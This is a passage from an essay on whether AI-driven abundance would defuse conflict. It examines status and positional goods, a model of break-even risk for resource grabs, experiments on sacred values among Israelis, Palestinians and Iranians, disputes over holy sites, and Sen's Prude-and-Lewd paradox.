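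*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to the sales themselves. It compares the plan to the privatisation of Russian industry after communism, when citizens received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people had control. It adds that if people expect today's wealth to buy the galaxies, they will grab what they can before AGI arrives and resist any safety measure that delays their reward. It proposes banning the sale of any resources that determine how long a person can live. This would prevent the concentration of ownership, but it would also rule out the trades that could nearly satisfy both sides.

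*On owning galaxies* rejects as unimaginative the assumption that property rights will survive superintelligence, so that people could exchange shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies. One reply predicts that companies will keep telling their AI systems to serve users and obey national law, in which case ownership might carry over. Neither outcome is certain enough to be the sole basis for a plan.

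The critic of *AI 2040* also proposes dividing space in stages. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and leave each shell beyond that for a later decision, so they could correct mistakes between rounds. *AI 2040* itself suggests something similar, with a tenth of all resources distributed at once, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. Staging would give people time to find out what they want once they are rich. But it works only if nobody sets out early, because a fast probe could cross the first 1,000 light years in little more than a thousand years and claim the next shell before anyone had decided who should have it.

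## Status and other goods that growth cannot multiply

A utilitarian with linear values benefits from every extra galaxy she gets, even if her rival gets one too. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive gains nothing from growth that enriches everyone at the same pace. Two cows might be enough for him if everyone else were poor, but a thousand galaxies would be too few if someone else had two thousand.

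In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, part of his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the British economist Fred Hirsch argued that no amount of growth can satisfy the desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. He expected these desires to matter more as people got richer. Once they had enough food, clothing and shelter, they would want country land, superior jobs and status symbols, and most would be disappointed. Quarrels over distribution would then return and "displace Smithian harmony by Hobbesian strife", which is nearly the opposite of what the abundance argument predicts.

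### Rank, shorelines and power

Hirsch coined the term "positional good" but never clearly defined it. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025) concludes that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply nobody can increase much, at least not soon or without spoiling them. Most economists now follow Robert Frank, who uses the term for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind. Frank's narrower definition leaves out some of Hirsch's examples, which are hard to supply more of but whose value doesn't depend heavily on comparison.

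Rank is the purest example of a good that growth cannot multiply. The noble families of medieval San Gimignano, in Tuscany, built about eighty towers to display their wealth and power. If every family had doubled the height of its tower, the town would have used much more masonry without changing which family had the tallest one.

Shoreline is scarce by nature. People enjoy swimming in the sea whether or not their neighbours can, so a beach isn't positional in Frank's sense. But it goes to whoever can pay most, and if all the bidders become a thousand times richer, the price can rise a thousandfold and leave the same people owning it. So, as Tyssedal stresses, even people who don't care about status have a reason to want more money than others.

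In *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, Lee (2016) accepts that some goods have an inherently limited supply but finds Hirsch needlessly gloomy about it. Lee summarises Hirsch as arguing that there will never be enough holiday homes in the Hamptons or places at Harvard for everyone. But growth can provide substitutes. A civilisation with a thousand times our resources could build new beaches and teach everyone as well as Harvard does. That would satisfy people who want to swim or learn, but not those who want the Hamptons because other people can't have them.

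Power over others is a third kind of good that growth cannot multiply, because one person can command only if others obey. Hirsch counted leadership jobs among his positional goods.

### Putting a weight on rank

A small change to Drexler's model shows how much a concern for rank matters. Suppose each party's utility is

(1 − s) × ln(own) + s × ln(own/other)

where s is the weight on rank. At s = 0 a party cares only about its own holding, as in Drexler's version, and at s = 1 it cares only about the ratio between the two. Each party starts with 0.5, a successful grab takes 90% of the enlarged total, and a failed one returns both to the start.

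In the last column of the table, the two parties want shoreline instead of status. Each spends a share s of its wealth on shoreline, and they divide the shoreline in proportion to their wealth.

| s | Break-even risk, rank, 50% growth | Break-even risk, rank, thousandfold growth | Break-even risk, shoreline, thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 29% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 75% | 46% |
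| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Caring about rank makes a grab more tempting. A party gains more from success, because winning pushes its rival down as well as lifting it up, and loses less from failure, because the lost growth affects only its own wealth, which has weight (1 − s). If a party puts half the weight on rank, resources would have to grow about 160 trillionfold to bring the break-even risk down to 8%. The shoreline has a weaker effect because a party wants the beach and gets no extra pleasure from its rival's loss.

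A party that cares only about rank has nothing to lose from a grab in this model, since failure leaves it level with its rival, just as a fair split would. The danger of coming second could deter it. If failure instead left it with 10% of the total and its rival with 90%, its break-even risk would be 50%, however much the total had grown.

### How much weight people give it

For *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) surveyed 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. They asked respondents to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and other people earned $25,000. In the second, the respondent earned $100,000 and other people earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others.

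In the formula above, a person prefers the $50,000 if s is greater than one-third. If half of the respondents had an s above that, the typical weight was about a third, which gives a break-even risk of 20% with thousandfold growth.

Respondents cared most about being ahead in attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor, and least about being ahead in vacation time. Only about a fifth chose to have less vacation in order to have more than others. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 follow-up, which found health and safety among the least positional concerns. That helps the abundance argument, because long and healthy lives are a large part of what its supporters promise.

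Later results complicate the ranking of goods. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, a survey experiment by Francisco Alpízar and colleagues, found that people also compare their vacations and insurance with other people's, and that they care about the absolute quality of their cars and houses too. All these surveys share the weakness that nobody had to live in the world they chose. Respondents might also have wondered what other problems a society would have if most people earned $25,000.

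Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2017), in *Choosing Your Pond*, studied a real decision instead. They followed 1,080 American medical students who were about to rank the hospitals where they would train for several years. Pay hardly varies between hospitals, so a student who picks a richer city will rank lower among its earners. The researchers gave students figures on local earnings and living costs, randomly choosing which of two official sources to use. Depending on the source, a student expecting $54,000 in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, might learn that they would earn more than 55% or 60% of local earners. Some students therefore saw a higher estimate of their future rank purely by chance.

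On average, students would accept living costs 0.9 percentage points higher to rank one percentage point higher in the city. If we roughly guess that a 1% pay rise moves someone near the middle of the American pay scale up by half a percentage point, the students' average weight on rank was a little under a third, about the same as in the Harvard survey. The break-even risk would then be about 19%.

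The average combines opposite preferences. Students with partners wanted to be richer than their neighbours, while single students preferred richer neighbours, perhaps because they hoped to date them. Students also cared much more about a hospital's prestige than about either money question. Prestige depends partly on rank, so the estimate may leave out the competition for status that mattered most to them.

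The economist Bryan Caplan (2025), in *People Barely Care About Relative Income*, argues that migration shows the opposite. Anyone can become relatively rich by moving to a poorer neighbourhood or country, but almost nobody moves for that reason. Readers replied that people take their old standards with them. An American who moves to Manila doesn't start to see a car as a rare luxury, and someone who leaves an elite university to stand out at a weak one loses status in most people's eyes. Caplan's observation counts against the idea that people care *only* about outranking their neighbours, but the medical students are better evidence of how much they care, because their job and pay stayed much the same wherever they went.

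These estimates suggest that abundance still discourages a typical person from grabbing resources, though much less than Drexler's figures imply. But anyone able to seize most of the world's resources has probably spent decades competing for rank, and may care about it far more than a medical student does.

### Everyone richer, and nobody overtaken

Drexler replies that growth can soften the problem of status "to some degree", because large differences in wealth can persist while everyone lives very well. The formula supports this, because if both parties' wealth grows a thousandfold, the ratio stays the same and both gain, unless they put no weight on their own wealth.

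This works only if everyone's wealth grows at a similar pace. A village that puts more than about 6% of the weight on rank is worse off by its own standards if its income rises by half while its neighbour's rises a thousandfold. If total wealth grows a thousandfold and one of two parties takes 90% of it, the other becomes two hundred times richer but still feels worse off if it puts more than 71% of the weight on rank.

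AI will probably change how people rank in status. A surgeon might become many times richer and still lose the standing her skill gave her, because a machine operates better than she does. Some people near the bottom put up with their position because they hope that they or their children will leave it. A settlement that kept everyone's rank the same would take away that hope and would be a form of lock-in.

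### A top place in many communities

Another reply is that people don't all compete for status in the same pursuits. One person wants to be the best chess player in town and another wants the most beautiful garden. Wealthy societies can support a vast number of communities built around such pursuits, which lets many more people come first in something.

Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?* About 6,600 Finns aged 35 to 45 guessed how their income ranked in several groups. The researchers then told most of them their true rank in one randomly chosen group: people of the same age, education, occupation or municipality, or the whole country. Learning that they ranked higher or lower than they had thought changed people's satisfaction with their income when the group was narrow, but the effect was small and statistically insignificant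 when the group was all of Finland. When participants could choose which rank to see, they most often chose their rank within their occupation and seldom their national rank.

People who compare themselves mainly with others like them may not much mind a trillionaire on another continent. The Finns also tended to underestimate their income rank, and those who did outnumbered those who overestimated it by almost nine to one. Accurate information therefore raised satisfaction overall, even though nobody's rank changed. It affected satisfaction with life as a whole less than satisfaction with income, which suggests that income rank isn't central to most people's happiness.

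But people cannot easily leave many of the groups that mattered, such as those born in the same year. Comparisons within an occupation also affected behaviour: people who learned that they ranked lower than they had expected went on to earn more. And even in a small group, only one person can rank first.

Communities may also compete with one another. Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey found that people were more likely to want to be ahead in public goods than in private ones. A town may be proud of its playgrounds partly because the next town's are worse. If groups feel that way about their temples or space fleets, splitting people into more communities will create new contests.

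### Agreeing to call off the race

Contests for status use up resources and leave most people where they were. Tyssedal describes Hirsch's example of leadership jobs, whose number hardly changes. As more people compete for them, they spend more years in education to reach jobs that their parents got with less. *Stratified Utopia* infers that negotiating parties would try to prevent such races, because each side would save the resources and keep its rank.

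Some people want to escape a contest but would not leave it on their own. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which American college students wanted payment to give up TikTok or Instagram while their fellow students stayed on. Yet many of the same users would have preferred a world without the platform. Their fear of missing out isn't quite a wish for rank, but it is similar in that each person joins partly because the others have.

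In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank proposes a charge on spending that forces others to spend more to keep up, similar to the charge factories pay for the pollution they release. A tax on towers, for example, would make every tower shorter without deciding whose should be tallest. Such a rule fits a thin framework fairly well because it limits how much people spend on a contest and leaves them free to enter it.

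People who care most about rank have the least reason to agree to stop competing for it. Suppose two rivals each spend a tenth of their wealth trying to get ahead and end up level. Agreeing to stop would gain each of them 0.105 units of utility if they cared only about wealth, half as much if they gave rank and wealth equal weight (s = 0.5), and nothing if they cared only about rank (s = 1). A rival who expects to win will want to keep competing. Abundance may prolong the competition, because people whose other wants are satisfied can afford to waste more on it.

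*Stratified Utopia* also expects that status seekers won't compete for distant galaxies, because people show off wealth through the price of what they own, not its mass. This would protect the bargain over the stars. But the most expensive places would be near Earth, so status seekers would compete for the same few shorelines and cities where people with everyday values want to live.

### A taste for scarcity

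A more pessimistic view is that people want scarcity and competition for their own sake, so whenever growth removes one cause of conflict, they will find something else to fight over and fight as much as before.

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, found something like this taste in experiments with real money. When they announced that some participants, chosen at random, would be barred from buying a T-shirt designed for the experiment, the rest were willing to pay almost 50% more for it. In an auction, four bidders who had seen two others shut out bid nearly 60% more on average than six bidders with nobody shut out, despite facing less competition. The extra demand disappeared when bidders knew that the excluded people had wanted the shirt less than they did. A later experiment with an art print found a similar increase online, where participants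 were anonymous and had nobody to impress.

Goods like these lose part of their value when everyone has a copy. But the experiments involved cheap novelties, and people who will pay 50% more for an exclusive T-shirt won't necessarily risk a war to have a planet to themselves.

The desire to compete is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because people can create scarcity on purpose. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would have left to strive for in a "solved world" where machines can do every useful task. One of his answers is games. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so having a robot carry it there wouldn't help. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet people still care who the human champion is, which suggests that such contests can keep their appeal after machines surpass every human player.

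Games suit a pluralist settlement well because the losers have agreed to play and can go home afterwards. They would satisfy someone who wants to win, but not someone who wants to win at the expense of people who never agreed to play.

### Power over others

Imas and Madarász call the motive behind their results superiority-seeking. In Chicago Booth's *What Drives Our Desire for Exclusivity*, Imas goes further, saying that excluding people from something they desire lets him "feel dominant over a different group". Owning a limited-edition T-shirt gives a mild form of this feeling, and ruling over people gives a much stronger one. Drexler treats power over others as an exception, writing that the value people place on it "remains problematic" even with vastly greater resources.

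His own reply about rank doesn't solve the problem of power. An heir who is a hundred times richer than his gardener keeps that lead if both become a thousand times richer, but the gardener no longer needs the job. Abundance makes people harder to command because they can afford to refuse. The heir can use a machine to keep his garden tidy, but if he wants human obedience, he has a reason to keep other people poor, or at least dependent on him.

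Having more communities would help people who want to lead willing followers, since every club and church needs officers. It wouldn't help a ruler who wants subjects who cannot leave. A thin framework could satisfy him only by failing to protect his subjects' right to leave.

Rivals for power don't have the same reason to limit their competition as rivals for status. Two families that agree to build shorter towers save stone and keep their ranking. But if two factions agree to limit what any ruler may do, both give up the chance to rule without that limit. They may still agree if each fears living under the other, but only if neither is confident of winning, and that motive is as strong in a poor country as in a rich one. Whichever faction wins can also rewrite the rules of the next contest, including any limit the two agreed on.

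## Experiments on sacred values among Israelis and Palestinians

A sacred value is one that its holders refuse to trade for money or other material goods. It need not be religious, since people can feel this way about racial equality or their country's independence. If the refusal is absolute, offering a thousand times as much money will not change it, whereas the noble families of San Gimignano might have agreed to build shorter towers if someone had paid them enough.

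### Why an offer can be an insult

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues distinguish taboo trade-offs, which weigh a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against money, from tragic trade-offs, which weigh two sacred values against each other, such as the lives of two children.

In one experiment, 228 participants read about a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would receive the only available liver. Participants rated their outrage on a seven-point scale.

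They were angriest when Robert let Johnny die to save the money. When he saved Johnny, average outrage was 1.5 if he decided quickly but 3.4 if he decided only after long thought. In the tragic version, long thought made people less outraged. They seem to have objected to Robert's weighing a child against money, even when he chose to save the child. A mediator who asks a people what it would take to give up their holy city may offend them in the same way, even before anyone mentions a sum.

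Tetlock and colleagues note, however, that people's choices can contradict their high-minded declarations. In *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003), Tetlock reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. Some researchers concluded that many sacred values are only "pseudosacred", and that people will compromise if they are offered enough in return.

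### Three versions of the same deal

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this on people with a large stake in a real conflict. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

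All the participants opposed the compromises in the study. The researchers separated those who might accept one for a large enough benefit from "moral absolutists", who would refuse however much their people gained. By this test, 46% of the settlers treated the Land of Israel as sacred. About four-fifths of the refugees treated the right of return as sacred. This right is the claim of Palestinian refugees to the homes they lost in what is now Israel. Among the students, 54% treated both the right of return and Jerusalem as sacred.

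Each participant read a hypothetical peace deal that would create two states. For a randomly chosen third, the deal included only a painful compromise by their own side. Another third read the same deal with an added material benefit, and the rest read it with an added symbolic concession from the other side. The researchers ran two such experiments in each population.

| Group | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
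|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs done to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
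| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the right of return as legitimate but admits no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right of return | The United States and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
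| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return as legitimate |

The researchers measured participants' anger and disgust at the deal, and how much participants expected their own people to support violence against it. They also measured how much joy refugees felt at the news of a suicide attack.

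The material benefit reduced anger and support for violence among people who did not hold the issue sacred, as an economist would expect, but it increased both among absolutists.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the students, an Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. If a fifth of them would otherwise have reacted that strongly, about one in nine would after the concession. Among the refugees, an Israeli concession also roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at a suicide attack. Among the settlers, a Palestinian concession cut the odds of intense support for violence to a quarter.

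The researchers designed these concessions to make no practical difference to the deal. In the first settler experiment, for instance, Israel would admit no refugees whether or not Palestinians renounced the right of return. Symbolic concessions also did not make participants noticeably more confident that the two sides would carry out the deal peacefully. This counts against the explanation that settlers may have valued the renunciation because they thought it would make later claims less likely.

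### What the benefits were

Two of the material benefits in the table are promises of a life of peace and prosperity rather than payments. This is close to what advocates of abundance would offer people for accepting a settlement. Absolutists reacted to these promises much as they did to cash.

The sums of money, however, were tiny compared with a thousandfold gain. Ginges and colleagues predicted that larger incentives would cause more outrage, but their experiments each compared a single benefit with none, so they didn't test this. An absolutist who is insulted by $1,000 a year might think harder about a cure for her child's illness or another century of life.

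The offers also differ from abundance because they required a concession in return. If AI made everyone rich whatever they believed about Jerusalem, nobody would be trying to buy their consent. The experiments are therefore better evidence against promising people wealth in exchange for accepting a settlement than against the idea that wealthier people might be more willing to compromise.

There is some evidence for that idea. Nachtwey and Tessler's *The Political Economy of Attitudes toward Peace among Palestinians and Israelis* used surveys from 1996 to 2001 and found that people's economic evaluations affected their attitudes to negotiation and compromise, both directly and indirectly. The Monkey Cage's *If you want Israelis to favor peace negotiations, let them trade stocks* (2018) describes an experiment by the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo, in which a short, intensive opportunity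 to trade stocks made Israelis much more willing to negotiate with the Palestinians. Nobody asked these Israelis to give up anything sacred, so they had no reason to see the stocks as a bribe. But people who are willing to negotiate may still refuse to accept the loss of East Jerusalem.

### Iran's nuclear programme and later studies

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues looked for the same effect in a much newer dispute. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), they asked 1,418 Iranians about a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up nuclear energy. Some participants read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others read that it would face more sanctions if it refused.

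The 14% who said that Iran should never stop its programme, whatever the benefits, approved of the deal less when it came with $40 billion or a threat. They also expected it to make Iranians angrier. Neither addition changed how much the other participants approved of the deal or how much anger they expected.

A second experiment asked about nuclear weapons instead of nuclear energy. The backfire effect did not appear, although 13% of participants (75 people) held the weapons programme sacred. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that Iranians associate nuclear energy more closely with sovereignty, religion and national pride. That is plausible, but with so few people holding the programme sacred, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant. Participants were also mostly male graduates recruited online,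 and more than 40% lived outside Iran.

In *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, Sheikh, Ginges and Atran list further replications in Indonesia, over Islamic law, and in India, over Kashmir and the site of the Babri mosque. The disputes are varied, but many of the studies share authors, and replications by independent teams would make the case stronger. Several of the main results, from 2007 and from Iran, also rely on one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily.

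The line between absolutists and everyone else may be less clear than the 2007 paper suggests. Sheikh and colleagues report that material incentives to give up the right of return backfired even among Palestinians who did not call that right sacred. A person might be willing to compromise for peace and still resent being offered money.

Estimates of how many people hold a value sacred also vary widely. In Sheikh and colleagues' survey of 1,200 Palestinians, 78% said that Palestinians should never compromise on the right of return, whatever the benefits or losses. For *How Gaza Sees the 2023–2025 War* (2025), Atran, Rodriguez-Gómez and colleagues interviewed 500 people in Gaza in January 2025, after fifteen months of war. Only 30% completely ruled out trading the right of return for peace, and 15% ruled out trading national sovereignty. The surveys covered different populations, so the lower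 figures do not prove that attitudes softened. Of the Gaza respondents, 82% still considered national sovereignty significantly more important than their family's safety.

A minority may be enough to wreck a settlement. Atran and colleagues classify a fifth of Gazans as "devoted actors", who hold Islamic law sacred, regard Palestine as inseparable from their own identity and are willing to make great sacrifices. They argue that such people can inspire many others to fight. Elections can also magnify small shifts. Ginges and colleagues note that Hamas won the 2006 popular vote by only 44% to 41% but took 57% of the seats in parliament.

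But sacred values can fade. Atran and colleagues give Germany and Japan after the Second World War as examples. They also cite evidence that threatening or marginalising a group can turn its ordinary values into sacred ones. If abundance made people feel safer, fewer disputes might become sacred, though none of these experiments tests that.

### The $50 billion plan

In June 2019, the Trump administration published the economic half of its Middle East peace plan, *Peace to Prosperity*, and presented it at a workshop in Bahrain. It proposed about $50 billion of investment over ten years, just over half of it for the West Bank and Gaza and the rest for Egypt, Jordan and Lebanon. Its aims included doubling Palestinian GDP and creating a million jobs. The Palestinian leadership boycotted the workshop and said that a political solution had to come first.

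This looks like the backfire effect on a national scale, but the Palestinians had other reasons to refuse. The United States had recently recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital, moved its embassy there and cut aid to Palestinians, so they did not trust it as a mediator. Much of the $50 billion was to come from loans and private investors, and nobody had firmly committed the money. The administration had also not yet published the political half of the plan, so even a negotiator who cared only about money would hesitate to accept without knowing what the Palestinians had to give up in return.

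The political half, published in January 2020, assigned Israel nearly all of Jerusalem, the settlements and the Jordan Valley, and ruled out any return of refugees to Israel. Palestinian leaders rejected it at once. They might well have rejected it even if they had held nothing sacred, because the terms were poor and the money was modest. The Palestinian share was roughly $560 a year for each of about five million people.

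Trump's February 2025 proposal went further in putting development first. The United States would take over Gaza and rebuild it as a resort, and the inhabitants would move elsewhere. Atran and colleagues argue that for Gazans, giving up the land voluntarily would mean ceasing to be Palestinian. Again, people have ordinary reasons not to want to leave their homes, so the hostile reaction is weak evidence about sacred values in particular. Trump's September 2025 plan also included economic development, but it let Gazans stay and began with a ceasefire and an exchange of hostages for prisoners. Israel and Hamas agreed to that first phase within two weeks.

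A successful deal can still include money. Atran and colleagues suggest that Palestinians could keep the right of return in principle while accepting limits on it in practice. Israel might apologise for the expulsions of 1948, admit a limited number of refugees and pay compensation to the victims' heirs. People can be insulted by money offered in exchange for a right, yet accept the same sum as an admission that the right was violated. The Century Foundation's *The Economic Foundation for Peace in Israel and Palestine* likewise argues that the economic and political problems have to be solved together.

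### Two claims to one site

People need few resources to honor most sacred values. They can keep the Sabbath, fast during Ramadan or teach their children an ancestral language on a very small income. Where groups hold different things sacred, abundance can give each of them land, buildings and security. It could also house every Palestinian refugee comfortably, which would satisfy those who mainly want a good home.

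AI-driven abundance could not give the same house in Jaffa to both a refugee's family and the present owners, and it could build only a replica of the hilltop in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), doubted that indivisible stakes explain many wars. War destroys lives and resources, which leaves room for a bargain that both sides prefer, as with rivals for the same galaxies. If they cannot divide the object, one side can take it and compensate the other with money or a concession on another issue, or they can take turns or draw lots. Fearon suspected that where such deals are impossible, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the object.

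The 2007 experiments show that a side payment can fail because the recipient takes it as an insult. Abundance also makes side payments less effective, because a payment works only if the recipient still wants what money can buy. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them, which makes them more reluctant to fight over wealth but also harder to pay to give up a shrine.

A lottery avoids putting a price on the site, but the loser may refuse to accept the result. Suppose two equally strong groups each value the site at 1, and a war over it would do 0.1 of damage to each. Before a coin toss, each group can expect 0.5 from the toss and only 0.4 from fighting, so both should agree to the toss. Afterward, the loser has nothing and can still expect 0.4 from fighting.

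Abundance could help enforce the result by giving the loser more to lose. Suppose war would destroy all the growth, as in Drexler's model, and the loser has logarithmic utility in wealth and an even chance of victory. If resources have grown by half, she should fight if she values the site more than a 2.25-fold rise in her wealth. If they have grown a thousandfold, the threshold is a millionfold rise. That would deter almost anyone who puts a finite value on the site, but not an absolutist. The deterrent is also weaker if the loser's material wants can be satisfied, because further growth then adds little to what she could lose.

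Believers might also object to gambling with a holy place. Some traditions allow it. In the Book of Joshua, the tribes of Israel receive their land by lot, and the result expresses God's will. But Jews and Muslims would both have to accept the same draw as God's will.

Jews and Muslims already take turns in Hebron, at the building over the traditional tomb of Abraham. Israel partitioned it after a Jewish settler murdered 29 Muslim worshippers there in 1994. The two communities normally use separate parts, and each has the whole building to itself for about ten days a year. The arrangement shows that a holy site can be physically divided, but Israeli soldiers enforce it, and many worshippers on both sides consider it unjust.

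A replica helps people who need somewhere to pray more than it helps people who care about what happened in a particular place. Hindu activists demolished the Babri mosque at Ayodhya in India in 1992. In 2019, the Supreme Court awarded the site to Hindus and ordered the government to give Muslims five acres elsewhere for a new mosque. With AI-driven abundance, builders could presumably have made the new mosque an exact copy of the old one, but it would still not have stood on the disputed ground, and it took a court's authority to settle who got that ground.

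Scholars disagree about whether such sites are indivisible by nature. *Topology of a Gordian Knot*, a preliminary draft by Assouline and Trager (2015), contrasts two views. Ron Hassner argues that the Temple Mount's indivisibility comes from religious attachments that leaders cannot easily redefine. Stacie Goddard argues that political rhetoric makes places indivisible, so the right leaders might be able to undo it.

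Assouline and Trager tested this in the West Bank and Gaza in 2014. All participants read about a deal that divided Jerusalem and allowed Jews to pray on the Haram, and most versions also divided sovereignty over the site. Approval was 24% when divided sovereignty was described as a Palestinian concession and 48% when the same division was described as something Palestinian leaders had forced on Israel. Support from the present and former muftis, Jerusalem's senior Muslim clerics, raised approval from 24% to 36%. Giving Palestinians full sovereignty over the site made no significant difference.

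This favours Goddard's view, but only 384 of the 1,054 households the researchers approached answered the questions and listened properly to the description. Some people became angry at being asked, and they may well have been the ones who held the site most sacred. The method would also be hard to use in a real negotiation, because an Israeli government would want to tell its voters that it had forced the concession on the Palestinians, and each public would hear what the other side's leaders said.

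It may be easier to agree on who can visit a holy site than on who owns it. In 2022, Elisa Cavatorta and colleagues asked representative samples of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank peace agreements with eight components. In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, they calculate that both groups preferred 55 of the 256 possible agreements to the status quo. The common ground included unrestricted access to holy sites for everyone, freedom of movement, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. *Surveys reveal zone of possible agreement for Israeli–Palestinian peace agreement*, a summary of the study, adds that these agreements did not always include what each side wanted most.

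Abundance could make access easier to provide by paying for transport, separate entrances and enough security to keep worshippers safe. But the survey measured what each population preferred overall, so an agreement could do well in the survey even if a determined minority found it intolerable. Cavatorta and colleagues also found that exposure to violence made people less willing to compromise, and they collected their data the year before the Gaza war began.

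## Richer voters and preferences about how other people live

Jews and Muslims who both claim the hilltop in Jerusalem want the same thing, but people can also fall out when neither wants anything the other has. A father with a good house and plenty of money may still be unable to bear how the family next door brings up its daughters. He has a preference about others, which is a preference about how other people live, even when it doesn't affect one's own life. A thin framework lets the neighbours run their own household, so he would have to put up with how they raise their daughters.

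The economist Amartya Sen proved that making everyone better off by their own standards can conflict with letting everyone live as they choose, once people have preferences about how others live. Abundance is supposed to achieve the first, and a thin framework is supposed to achieve the second.

### Two readers and one book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with a common objection to majority voting, that it is illiberal. If you want pink walls in your own home, society should let you have them even if most of your neighbours would prefer them white. Sen asked whether a society could protect even a little of this liberty without ever passing up a Pareto improvement.

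His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes, and two possible readers, usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would rather see Prude made to read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
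| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's own reading is at stake, so a liberal lets him decide, and he chooses not to read it. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides, and he reads it. On liberal grounds, then, Lewd should be the one to read the book. But both men would rather that Prude read it than Lewd, so giving it to Prude instead would be a Pareto improvement, even though Prude doesn't want to read it and Lewd does. Whichever of the three outcomes society picks, another is better on grounds of either liberty or the Pareto principle.

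Sen proved that no method of social choice can simultaneously work for whatever preferences people have, rank one option above another whenever everyone does, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each.

The conflict in the example doesn't depend on how rich the two men are, since their rankings of the three outcomes can stay the same even if both incomes rise a thousandfold. Printing more copies doesn't help either. Suppose each man has his own copy, and that both of them reading is the worst outcome for Prude and the best for Lewd. Whatever the other does, Prude prefers not to read and Lewd prefers to read. If each follows that preference, only Lewd reads, yet both men would be happier if only Prude did. Giving each of them a planet would help only if Prude stopped caring about Lewd's reading once Lewd was out of sight.

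### Let them make a deal

One reply is that Prude and Lewd can sign a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Each gives up a liberty voluntarily, and both prefer the result. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a Crooked Timber blog post, considers this perfectly liberal because both men are free to choose and make contracts, though it thinks they are foolish to reach a Pareto optimal outcome this way.

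The reply shows that liberty and Pareto improvement are compatible if people may trade their liberties away. But both men have a reason to cheat. Prude would like to skip the book, and Lewd would like to read it in secret, so somebody has to check what each reads at home. AI could do this cheaply, and the contract would then hold. But many liberals would dislike a society that monitors people's reading because their neighbours have traded for a say in what they read.

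Contracts also favour the rich. A wealthy church could pay poor families to raise their children in its faith, and the parents might accept because they needed the money. Abundance would help, since people who don't need the money can refuse such offers.

Abundance would not necessarily make it easier for equally rich people to agree. Suppose Prude and Lewd each earn $100,000 a year and have logarithmic utility. Prude would give up 26% of his income to stop Lewd reading a book, and Lewd would want 22% more income not to read it, so a payment of $24,000 satisfies both. If both become a thousand times richer, these percentages stay the same, and they could agree on a payment of $24 million. If Lewd had wanted 30%, they could not have agreed on a payment at either level of wealth.

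### Ignore what they want for each other

Another reply is to ignore preferences about others. If society counts only what each man wants to read himself, Lewd reads the book, Prude doesn't, and the paradox disappears.

The problem with ignoring such preferences is that a Pareto improvement is meant to leave people better off by their own preferences. Prude prefers that Lewd not read the book, so he is worse off when Lewd reads it, and telling him that this preference doesn't count won't make him happier with the result. A framework may be right to ignore them, but its supporters then can't promise that it will satisfy everyone, and the people it disappoints are the ones whose agreement is hardest to win.

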